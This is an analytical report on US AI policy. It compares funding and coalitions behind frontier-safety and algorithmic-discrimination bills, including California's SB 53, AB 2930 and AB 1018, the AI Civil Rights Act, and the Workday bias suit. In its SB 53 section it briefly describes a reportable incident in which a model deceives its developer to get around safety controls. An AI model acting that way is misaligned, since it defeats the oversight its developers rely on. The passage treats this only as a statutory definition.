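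Only part of Humanity AI's $100 million a year will pay for work on discrimination. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, labor and security. In May 2026 it made its first pooled grants, totaling $8 million, and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. TechEquity and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both supporters of AB 2930, got $500,000 each, as did DAIR and the AI Now Institute. Around the same time, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for one AI safety laboratory, Redwood Research.

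Coefficient Giving's figures mainly cover research and training, not lobbying for bills. The ten foundations also make grants outside Humanity AI, and their total spending on civil-rights work in AI is unknown. But the funding gap is so wide that adjusting for both would not close it.

A funding gap does not show that one side took the other's money. Moskovitz and Tuna were not going to give their fortune to civil-rights groups, and none of the Ford Foundation's $16 billion endowment can go to Redwood Research unless Ford chooses to fund it. Foundations on the civil-rights side have also kept giving. Ford granted DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, months after warnings of extinction made the front page. Humanity AI followed two years later. Fear of catastrophe may even have helped persuade foundations that AI needed their attention, though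 they cite worries about jobs, art and democracy.

Unequal growth could still affect policy even if no grants are diverted from one field to the other. A legislator who wants advice on AI will find more researchers, reports and briefings from a field with ten times the money. Richer organizations can also hire away staff, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent. There is no evidence that civil-rights groups have lost people this way. This version of the money argument is the most worth checking because it depends only on a difference in wealth, which plainly exists.

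### Separate agendas without a disagreement

Separate funders and separate skills can explain much of the split between the two kinds of bill, even if nobody on either side thinks the other is wrong. For example, a civil-rights group might have 1,000 hours a year for work on legislation and a director who believes that a discrimination bill and a frontier bill matter equally. Its lawyers know disparate-impact law, so with 500 hours on the discrimination bill they might win a better definition or an extra notice requirement. If they spent those hours on the frontier bill, they would use much of the time learning how developers test models, only to make points that specialist groups were already making. The group would therefore do better to spend all 1,000 hours on the discrimination bill.

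An AI safety group with the same beliefs would make the opposite choice for the same reason. Committee staff would then receive two sets of letters with few signers in common, roughly as happened in California in 2024.

Grants reinforce the pattern because they are made for specific purposes. AI Now's $500,000 from Humanity AI is for work on AI's effects on labor, climate and government, so spending it on testing for biological weapons would be hard to justify. On the frontier-safety side, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research instead of taking applications, so it might never notice a civil-rights group that wanted to start working on frontier safety. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint, which gives it a reason to favor large grants to organizations it already knows.

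Funding for work on present harms and frontier risks overlaps somewhat. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and AI, a subject close to the concerns of frontier bills. A well-chosen grant like this may do more to bring the two agendas together than any argument about which risk is greater.

### Whether frontier campaigns enlarge the audience

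The opposite theory is that alarm about advanced AI helps every AI bill, because people who start to worry about the technology want it regulated in general. The Zurich experiments offer a little support. In the first, existential headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 of a point. The increase in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance. The growth in press coverage after ChatGPT also fits the theory, but millions of people were using ChatGPT, and that probably contributed more to the growth than any warning did.

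Some legislators now address both concerns in one bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reports that 2026 bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined rules against catastrophic harm with protections for children. The two concerns also came together in New York, where parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children lobbied for the RAISE Act.

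In these examples, though, a present harm seems to be drawing attention to the frontier rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) would predict this. They argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and cannot see themselves in the story. Public concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, frontier campaigners need to reach people worried about present harms more than civil-rights groups need to reach people worried about catastrophe.

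Growing attention to AI has also done little for discrimination bills so far. The number of state AI bills doubled between 2024 and 2025, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that legislators introduced more in 2026 than ever before. Over the same period, states passed no new broad law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado gave up most of the one it had. Lawmakers who wanted to act on AI had many other bills to choose from, and voting to make chatbots identify themselves as machines was far easier than fighting the state's employers, banks and landlords.

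## When civil-rights groups endorsed frontier safety rules

At least four civil-rights groups endorsed a state frontier bill in 2024 or 2025. The Latino Community Foundation and the National Organization for Women backed California's SB 1047. TechEquity and Rights4Girls, which works to end violence against girls, backed the state's next frontier bill, SB 53. None of the four is known to have supported both. In 2026, several large national civil-rights organizations signed a letter to Congress alongside AI safety groups, but the letter was about workers and the powers of states and did not endorse a frontier bill.

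### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based much of the new one on a report by experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models. Wiener told a July hearing that it was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

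The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill's fullest duties, which apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It chooses its own methods but must then follow the framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in them.

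Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries.

All frontier developers, including those with less revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if nobody was hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such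 behavior.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions prohibit a developer from punishing employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the provisions in September, so an outside tester has no protection under the law.

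The law also sets up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster first proposed in SB 1047, if the legislature provides the money. Three seats are for labor organizations, and another three are for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. As with SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, discrimination by itself does not count as a catastrophic risk.

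### Registered positions on SB 53

The table compares positions on the two California frontier bills. The SB 1047 positions come from a list that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compiled in June 2024. The SB 53 positions combine the same committee's list for a September 11, 2025, hearing with the list in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which staff verified on September 9.

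| Organization | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| TechEquity | Not listed | Support |
| Rights4Girls | Not listed | Support (Assembly list only) |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support | Not listed |
| National Organization for Women | Not listed in June; the sponsors named it as an ally in September | Not listed |
| Greenlining Institute | Not listed | Not listed |
| Equal Rights Advocates | Not listed | Not listed |
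| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Not listed |
| Consumer Reports | Not listed | Not listed |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Not listed | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
| Economic Security California Action | Support (co-sponsor) | Support (co-sponsor) |
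| Omidyar Network | Not listed | Support (Senate list only) |

The Assembly list has 56 entries but only 54 supporters, because three of the entries are names for Encode. TechEquity and Rights4Girls are the only two that clearly count as civil-rights groups. Most of the others are AI safety organizations, startups, and children's safety groups. As with SB 1047, every listed opponent is a business group.

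TechEquity is the more significant newcomer because it was also sponsoring AB 1018, California's broad discrimination bill, with SEIU California that year. Both official sponsors of the discrimination bill therefore supported the frontier bill too, which shows that an organization could support both agendas despite two years of separate lists.

TechEquity's reasons for supporting SB 53 are unknown. At the July hearing, two witnesses could speak for the bill, and everyone else, including Megan Abell of TechEquity, could give only a name, an organization and a position. The Senate floor analysis takes its main argument for the bill from a letter that Encode (2025) published on August 7. The analysis attributes the argument to "a coalition of technology equity advocacy groups", which sounds as if it includes TechEquity, but neither TechEquity nor Rights4Girls is among the letter's 34 signers.

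The two analyses don't give Rights4Girls' reasons either. It appears on the Assembly list with several groups that joined between April and September, including ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Common Sense Media. It may have come to support SB 53 through the campaign for children's online safety, though the bill does little about the abuses of girls that the group usually works on.

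One funder among the newcomers, the Omidyar Network, did explain its support. It is one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI, which supports the DAIR and AI Now institutes. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Wiener's office, that the bill "democratizes AI, safeguards the public, and gives companies the clarity they need". His case for the bill is broad and puts access to AI before safety.

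### Whistleblower protection and public computing

Rights groups may have endorsed frontier bills because the bills contain provisions they want for reasons other than frontier safety. SB 53 is a good test because it consisted only of whistleblower protection and CalCompute until the summer of 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 16 supporters and no opponents for that version in April.

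Oakland Privacy, one of the 16, had wanted changes to SB 1047 but supported SB 53 before the bill contained any duty to assess or disclose risks. The two shared provisions were evidently enough to win its support.

The explanation works less well for TechEquity. It was not on the April list and first appeared in July, after Wiener had added the transparency and incident-reporting rules. SB 1047 had also included whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but TechEquity had registered no position on that bill by June 2024, so those two provisions alone cannot explain why the group signed on a year later.

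Economic Security California Action, the economic-justice group that co-sponsored both bills, cared most about public computing. Its director, Teri Olle, used her time at the July hearing to discuss CalCompute. She said that Stanford had 300 of the specialized chips that AI research needs, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. But a group could support CalCompute and still oppose frontier rules. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress said at the same hearing, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill."

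Some of SB 53's less prominent provisions could help people who work on discrimination. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees of a large frontier developer can most likely use the company's anonymous internal channel to report violations of the law. An engineer who found a model contributing to illegal discrimination could probably report it there, though not as a catastrophic risk.

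Frontier developers must also publish the intended uses of each model and any general restrictions on how customers may use it. If a developer's published terms prohibit using a model to screen tenants, a housing group could cite those terms against a landlord's software supplier. No civil-rights group is known to have given either provision as a reason for supporting SB 53.

### Lighter duties

SB 53 was also easier to endorse than SB 1047 because it required less of developers. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to the Assembly committee that its requirements would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed. The August letter's signers called the bill a "low-burden transparency and reporting regime".

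Supporting SB 1047 meant taking a position on shutdown controls, liability and the future of open models, which some academic researchers depend on. A civil-rights group could support SB 53 without settling those questions. Its provisions on publishing assessments and protecting whistleblowers were also familiar to organizations that had spent two years asking for notices and impact assessments.

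When TechEquity registered its support on July 16, SB 53 still required independent audits from 2030. In September, Wiener dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes came too late to explain TechEquity's support. The July version may have appealed to it more, because it had asked for independent audits in AB 2930. The Assembly committee's September list does not show that TechEquity approved of the final text, because the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

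The earlier endorsements also count against the explanation that civil-rights groups were waiting for lighter duties. The Latino Community Foundation and the National Organization for Women supported SB 1047, which mandated audits and banned risky releases, but they are not on the lists of supporters for its milder 2025 successor. If the explanation were right, more groups should have signed on that year, but the Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates and Consumer Reports were still not listed.

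Some might have seen the light duties as a weakness. The coalition on AB 2930 had argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it audits itself. SB 53 in its final form lets frontier developers choose their own tests and does not require an independent check of the results. There is no evidence that a civil-rights group stayed away for this reason, but the objection would have fit what these groups had said about discrimination bills.

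TechEquity's support may have more to do with its existing views and alliances than with the shared provisions or the lighter duties. Samantha Gordon, its chief program officer, had already called the legislature's passage of SB 1047 important progress. By July 2025 TechEquity was working closely on AB 1018 with Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had just negotiated amendments to SB 53, and with SEIU California, which had supported SB 1047. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the timing better than the other two.

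### The AI Civil Rights Act

The civil-rights groups' own federal priority is a discrimination bill, the AI Civil Rights Act. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced it on December 2, 2025. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference joined them at the press conference, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025).

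The bill would prohibit companies from developing or using AI tools that discriminate, and would require independent audits of how the tools treat Black people and other protected groups. Companies would have to test their algorithms before and after deploying them, according to the Office of Representative Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). Government Executive (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill, which would also let people choose whether a human or an algorithm makes the final decision. The bill would give people across the country several of the protections that California's coalition had failed to get into AB 2930.

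MeriTalk reports that many organizations endorsed the bill, including civil-rights groups, unions and consumer advocates. Deaf Equality was one of them. Its chief executive, Howard Rosenblum, said in *AI Civil Rights Endorsements*, a document from Senator Markey's office, that civil-rights protections "must be built into" AI as it becomes common in daily life.

An earlier version, introduced in September 2024, never got out of committee. The House sent the new version to two committees the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *H.R. 6356* lists no later action. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

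Sponsors reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act while Republicans in Congress were considering adding a moratorium on state AI laws to a defense bill. *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (Whitford, 2025) reports that the act would set a minimum standard, so states could keep or pass stricter laws. A moratorium, by contrast, would stop states from regulating AI and might not put a national rule in place.

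### The letter to Congress

Forty organizations made the same demand for a floor in a letter to Congress in early 2026. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group focused on workers, led the effort with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other organizations, and published the letter as *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. The page does not list a delivery date, but the letter was online by April 30.

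The signers wrote that employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination, violate their privacy and damage their families' economic stability. They asked Congress to give workers a central place in any federal AI law and praised members who had introduced bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market data. They also wrote that federal legislation "should be a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could pass stronger protections.

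The Leadership Conference, the National Action Network, the National Women's Law Center and the National Black Worker Center all signed. Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, and the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed. Other signers included Encode AI, which co-sponsored both of California's frontier bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

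The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, and Oxfam America signed the letter to Congress after it was sent, according to a May 7 update to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The original recipients therefore saw Encode's name next to those of the civil-rights groups, but not the Future of Life Institute's.

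These signatures are not endorsements of frontier rules, since a civil-rights group could agree with the whole letter and still think that catastrophic risk is a distraction. The letter does not mention any frontier bill, AI-enabled weapons or the loss of control over AI. Its closest reference is to a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping existing rules for AI security.

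In this case, if anything, the safety groups took up the civil-rights groups' concerns. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter about discrimination, surveillance and jobs. The pause letter had led DAIR and other critics to accuse the institute of neglecting such harms. Three years later, it signed a letter almost entirely about them, which at least shows that it was willing to publicly support work on present harms.

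### Preemption as common ground

Opposition to federal preemption is a better explanation for the letter than for any endorsement of a state frontier bill. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could void SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as Colorado's law on automated decisions, so groups that disagree about which of these laws matters most can all defend the states' right to pass them. The signers accused the Trump administration of siding with "tech oligarchs" and wrote that the AI industry and its allies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 trying to stop state lawmaking.

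The Latino Community Foundation and the National Organization for Women supported SB 1047 in 2024, before Congress took up the ten-year moratorium, so preemption cannot explain their support.

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws might have helped SB 53. Congress had just rejected it when Wiener added the transparency rules, and in a July statement published by Encode, Olle cited its defeat as a reason for California to act at once. Wiener also brought up the moratorium at the July hearing, where he complained that Congress was doing "literally nothing" itself and TechEquity registered its support for the bill. But the moratorium threatened discrimination laws as much as safety laws, and the Greenlining Institute and Equal Rights Advocates still did not register positions on SB 53.

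SB 53 itself preempts local law. It bars California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a limit Wiener accepted in amendments that addressed industry concerns. The frontier groups' objection to preemption therefore depends partly on which government preempts and whether it leaves a real standard in place. The national civil-rights groups have a similar view of federal law. They want Congress to set minimum rules but object to it overriding stronger ones.

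A federal bill that displaced only state frontier laws and left state discrimination laws alone would test the alliance more, because Encode would lose two statutes it had campaigned for and the Leadership Conference would lose none of its priorities. The letter's principle would still apply, because the signers asked Congress to leave states room to respond to changing AI risks and did not limit this to risks at work. The Leadership Conference and its allies would then have to decide whether to spend time and influence defending frontier laws they had not asked for.

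## Why frontier bills became law and discrimination bills stalled

By the end of 2026, California and New York had frontier AI laws. Neither had passed a broad discrimination bill, and Colorado had replaced its discrimination law without ever enforcing it. The table shows how far the main bills got. It includes SB 7 and SB 947, two California bills on employers' use of software to manage workers, because business groups also opposed them and one became law.

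| Bill | Kind | In the legislature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Frontier | Passed | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Frontier | Passed | Signed |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Frontier | Passed | Signed after lawmakers agreed to weaken it |
| SB 24-205 (Colorado, 2024) | Discrimination | Passed | Signed, then replaced |
| AB 2930 (California, 2024) | Discrimination | Passed the Assembly only | Died |
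| AB 1018 (California, 2025–26) | Discrimination | Passed the Assembly only | Died |
| New York AI Act (2025–26) | Discrimination | Passed the Senate only, twice | Died |
| SB 7 (California, 2025) | Workplace | Passed | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (California, 2026) | Workplace | Passed | Signed |

Legislators in California and New York passed strong frontier bills, but the governors objected. The discrimination bills in those states never reached a governor, though they had plenty of votes in the first chamber. AB 2930 and AB 1018 each got 50 votes in the California Assembly, two more than the frontier bill SB 1047.

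### Who had to comply

KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed AB 2930, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble, and the drug makers Genentech and Pfizer. Such companies had much less reason to fight SB 1047, since they did not train the largest AI models.

The businesses that AB 2930 covered already had trade associations to speak for them. This mattered because a few very large companies can otherwise organize more easily than thousands of small ones, so a bill that covers many businesses does not always face stronger opposition. In April 2024, 21 business groups signed CCIA's letter against the bill, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024). CCIA represents computer and communications companies, but the other signers represented insurers, hotels, retailers, manufacturers, real-estate agents and staffing agencies. Legislators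 have employers like these in their districts even when they have no AI developers there.

Public bodies also had a stake in the discrimination bills. AB 2930 covered state and local agencies until the August 2024 cuts. Zweifel-Keegan noted a Bloomberg report that the Senate Appropriations Committee may have made those cuts to reduce the bill's cost. AB 1018 covered government agencies again, and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, opposed it unless Bauer-Kahan amended it. The council wrote in its *Senate Floor Alert* that it shared the goal of keeping people from handing their decisions over to automated systems.

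However, SB 947 became law despite equally broad opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) lists about 50 opponents, including farmers, grocers, hospitals, cities, counties, Uber and Lyft. But SB 947 had strong union support. According to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), labor leaders had told Governor Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them. No civil-rights group is known to have had similar leverage. Union support was not always enough, since AB 1018 failed to become law even though SEIU California had co-sponsored it.

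### What the business letters objected to

The groups behind the April 2024 letter called AB 2930 too broad. It covered 11 subjects, from employment to voting, and they argued that each was complex enough for its own bill. They suggested that a business might have to comply just for using calendar software to find time for a job interview. That was unlikely, because the bill then covered only tools specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, for consequential decisions.

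Their hospital example was better. If an emergency room used software to decide whom to treat first, the bill might have required staff to notify patients before treating them. The duty to give notice was broader than the right to opt out, which covered only decisions that software made alone and so would rarely have applied there.

The groups also objected to the cost of requiring both the developer and the deployer to assess the same tool every year, even if nothing had changed. They argued that neither could do this well, because an employer may not understand how the software works and a vendor may not know how the employer has modified it. Bauer-Kahan partly met this objection in June by letting many deployers rely on the developer's assessment.

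The groups also considered the penalties punitive. The bill allowed penalties per violation of up to $10,000 in administrative cases and $25,000 in civil suits over algorithmic discrimination, while the state's privacy law set a maximum of $2,500, or $7,500 for intentional violations. They called the bill's grace period for fixing problems illusory. It protected a company only from an injunction, not from penalties, and the company had to state in writing that no further violations would occur. This criticism was fair because few companies could honestly promise that about software that keeps changing.

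The groups also feared that many of California's 482 municipalities and 58 counties would duplicate the bill with their own rules on impact assessments, and they wanted the bill to prohibit this. They argued that automated tools can reduce human bias, and that heavy regulation would discourage companies from using them. But a company cannot know whether its tool reduces bias without testing it, and testing was the bill's main requirement.

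Advocates answered that they were asking for very little. When Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018 in 2025, TechEquity's Samantha Gordon called its protections "simple", according to Bauer-Kahan's office. Companies would have to test their tools for bias and tell people when AI played a role in critical decisions about them. This fairly summarizes the bill's purpose but leaves out the appeals, data corrections and record-keeping that businesses also expected to pay for.

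### Whether weaker bills pass

The frontier laws fit the theory that a bill has to be narrowed to become law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, and signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act after lawmakers agreed to changes that removed a similar ban.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by size and cost without considering how people used them. He later signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by computing power. SB 53's lighter duties therefore probably mattered more to him than his stated objection, although the bill also drew on a report by experts he had appointed.

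The same thing happened with the workplace bills. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" and to limits on employers' use of customer ratings. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned with SB 947, which dropped the limits on customer ratings and no longer required employers to notify workers before using a tool or to tell job applicants about it. Business groups still complained that SB 947 undid many of the amendments they had won in SB 7.

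SB 947's ban on firing or disciplining people by software alone may affect relatively few managers. Its supporters cited a survey by the company ResumeBuilder in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20 percent of those let it decide without human input. That is

0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12,

or 12 percent of all managers. A single commercial survey gives only a rough idea, but it suggests that most employers could obey the ban without changing much.

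AB 1018 was also narrowed, and still failed. By August 2026 it no longer required impact assessments or audits, and most of its remaining duties applied only after a decision went against someone. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed, objecting that the bill would still create a new state framework for compliance and liability. Almost any bill on the subject would do that, so further cuts might not have ended the council's opposition.

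Even after Bauer-Kahan's cuts, AB 1018 contained some of the provisions that business groups liked least. CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools*, a February 2025 position paper from the California Chamber of Commerce, offered support for a bill limited to impact assessments. It called notices, opt-outs and appeals unnecessary for preventing discrimination. The final version of AB 1018 dropped the assessments but kept notices and appeals. It did meet another of the Chamber's conditions by letting only the attorney general enforce it.

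AB 1018 is therefore weak evidence about whether the approach that worked for SB 53 would work for a discrimination bill. A discrimination bill modeled on SB 53 would require companies to publish a plan for testing their tools, follow it and report the results, but it would not ban risky tools. None of the main bills in California, Colorado or New York took that form. Civil-rights groups might not have wanted such a bill, because a company could choose a test that its tool was sure to pass.

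Shorter bills that extend older laws have done better. In August 2024, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, best known for its rules on chatbots, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims. That provision took effect on October 1, 2026. Neither requires an annual impact assessment, so a company that never tests its software has little new work to do.

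Independent audits have also become law in a milder form. The coalition on AB 2930 wanted mandatory audits, and lawmakers removed them from both SB 53 and AB 1018. In 2026 California instead adopted a voluntary system. Bauer-Kahan's bill creates a registry of AI auditors, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's sets up a process for approving organizations that assess large models (McNerney's office, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*). According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

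### The politics of disparate impact

Discrimination bills face a political risk that frontier bills do not, because they can make companies responsible for unequal effects. President Trump and his Justice Department consider such liability unconstitutional, but nobody has a comparable objection to testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

This dispute contributed to the retreat in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit weeks before lawmakers replaced the act. It does not explain why AB 2930 died in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The business groups that opposed the bill did not ask California to abandon disparate impact. They wanted the bill to use the definitions in existing civil-rights statutes, and California's main employment statute covers unequal effects.

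The federal attack may have made legislators more cautious by 2026. The Orange County Business Council warned that it was unclear how AB 1018 would fit with changing federal requirements. But the council did not mention disparate impact, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also threatened frontier laws.

The federal retreat gives civil-rights groups a reason to want stronger state laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, supported a job applicant's suit against Workday and cited its own guidance on algorithms. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

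### Whether existing law is enough

Business groups argued throughout that discrimination by software was already illegal. The California Chamber of Commerce cited the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers jobs and housing, and the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers how businesses treat customers. Both laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

The Chamber was right about what the law prohibits. Bauer-Kahan herself told CalMatters in 2024 that California had "strong anti-discrimination protections" but that people needed more information about these systems. In the earlier hiring example, the employer's tool passed women at 60 percent of the men's rate. Existing law lets a rejected woman sue over that disparity, but she would first have to learn about it.

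The argument was especially useful against AB 2930 because two California agencies were already drafting rules on automated decisions. Both sets of rules covered employment, the one subject left in the bill after the August cuts. A senator could therefore let the bill die and expect regulators to deal with much of the problem. No California agency was drafting similar rules on catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 1047.

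### California's two sets of regulations

The Civil Rights Council, which writes rules for the state's Civil Rights Department, finished first, and its employment rules took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the Fair Employment and Housing Act to any automated system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, and they cover employers with five or more workers. An employer breaks the law if its system discriminates against a protected group, including through an unjustified disparate impact.

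Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. The rules do not require them to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how good and how recent the tests were, and what they did about the results. The rules also clarify that a company that screens applicants for an employer, such as a software vendor, can count as the employer's agent.

These rules gave civil-rights groups some things that AB 2930 did not. They cover tools that only assist a recruiter, and people can sue under the underlying act after filing a complaint with the Civil Rights Department. In the hiring example, a woman's lawyer could ask for the records of all 400 applicants and calculate the selection rates. But the employer does not have to tell her that it used the software, explain the result or hire an independent auditor. The rules do not cover tenants, borrowers or patients.

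The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover more subjects. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part applies to decisions about jobs, pay, housing, education, lending and health care. A business must tell people before it uses an automated tool, explain on request how the tool reached its result, and usually offer a way to opt out or appeal. It must also assess the privacy risks of using the tool. Employers do not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool that they use only to judge applicants' ability to do the job, if it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

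These rules give people the notice and explanation that the coalition had wanted in AB 2930, but only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. The agency's early drafts also covered software that substantially helped a person decide. An employer can avoid the rules by giving the decision to someone who understands the software's output, has the authority to overrule it and considers other relevant information. Such a review may protect an applicant whose score is obviously wrong but, like human review in Colorado, is unlikely to reveal a wider pattern of discrimination. People also cannot sue over violations.

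Business groups had tried to stop the agencies from going this far. In their April 2024 letter, they complained that the privacy agency's board had voted only 3 to 2 to advance its draft, and that the draft exceeded the authority voters had given the agency. They wanted AB 2930 to limit what agencies could do, and the Chamber repeated this demand in 2025 as a condition for supporting any future bill. Civil-rights groups could therefore have lost the regulations by compromising on the Chamber's terms, which made a weak statute less attractive to them.

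### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of existing law is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit that the job applicant Derek Mobley filed in 2023. He and other applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday denies this.

The case supports the business groups' claim that older laws can apply to new software. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss it in 2024. On June 22, 2026, according to HR Dive, she also let applicants from outside California sue under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act because Workday has its headquarters and designed its tools there. If that ruling stands, the Civil Rights Council's rules could help applicants in other states when the vendor is based in California.

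The disparate-impact claims in the case have also survived so far. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a list of developments in the case, shows that in July 2026 a judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that let applicants bring these claims under federal age-discrimination law. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, had supported the applicants on this point.

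Getting evidence has been harder. On June 1, 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand it over. A company can therefore test its software through its lawyers and keep the results from the people suing it. Under the June 2024 version of AB 2930, employers would have had to give each applicant a summary of the latest impact assessment. The summary would have revealed less than the raw data but more than the applicants suing Workday have received from its tests.

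Private suits also depend on the competence of the lawyers who bring them. In January, the judge said the evidence indicated that the applicants' attorneys had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could handle a class action.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally approved a collective action on the age claim, which people must sign up to join. More than 15,000 have done so. The applicants also want class actions, which would include everyone who qualifies unless they opt out. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the classes and break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

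Workday argues that the classes would cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It says that it is a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to use them and how to set them up. These differences are a serious obstacle to a single trial, because a feature might disadvantage older applicants at one employer but not at another.

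Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective. To belong to the collective, applicants must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which is hard if they never received a notice.

Mills reports that the court will hear the request to break up the collective on March 9, 2027, four years after the case began. If Workday wins, each of the 15,000 people would have to pursue an age claim alone. Few would probably continue, since an expert analysis of the software could cost far more than one applicant could recover.
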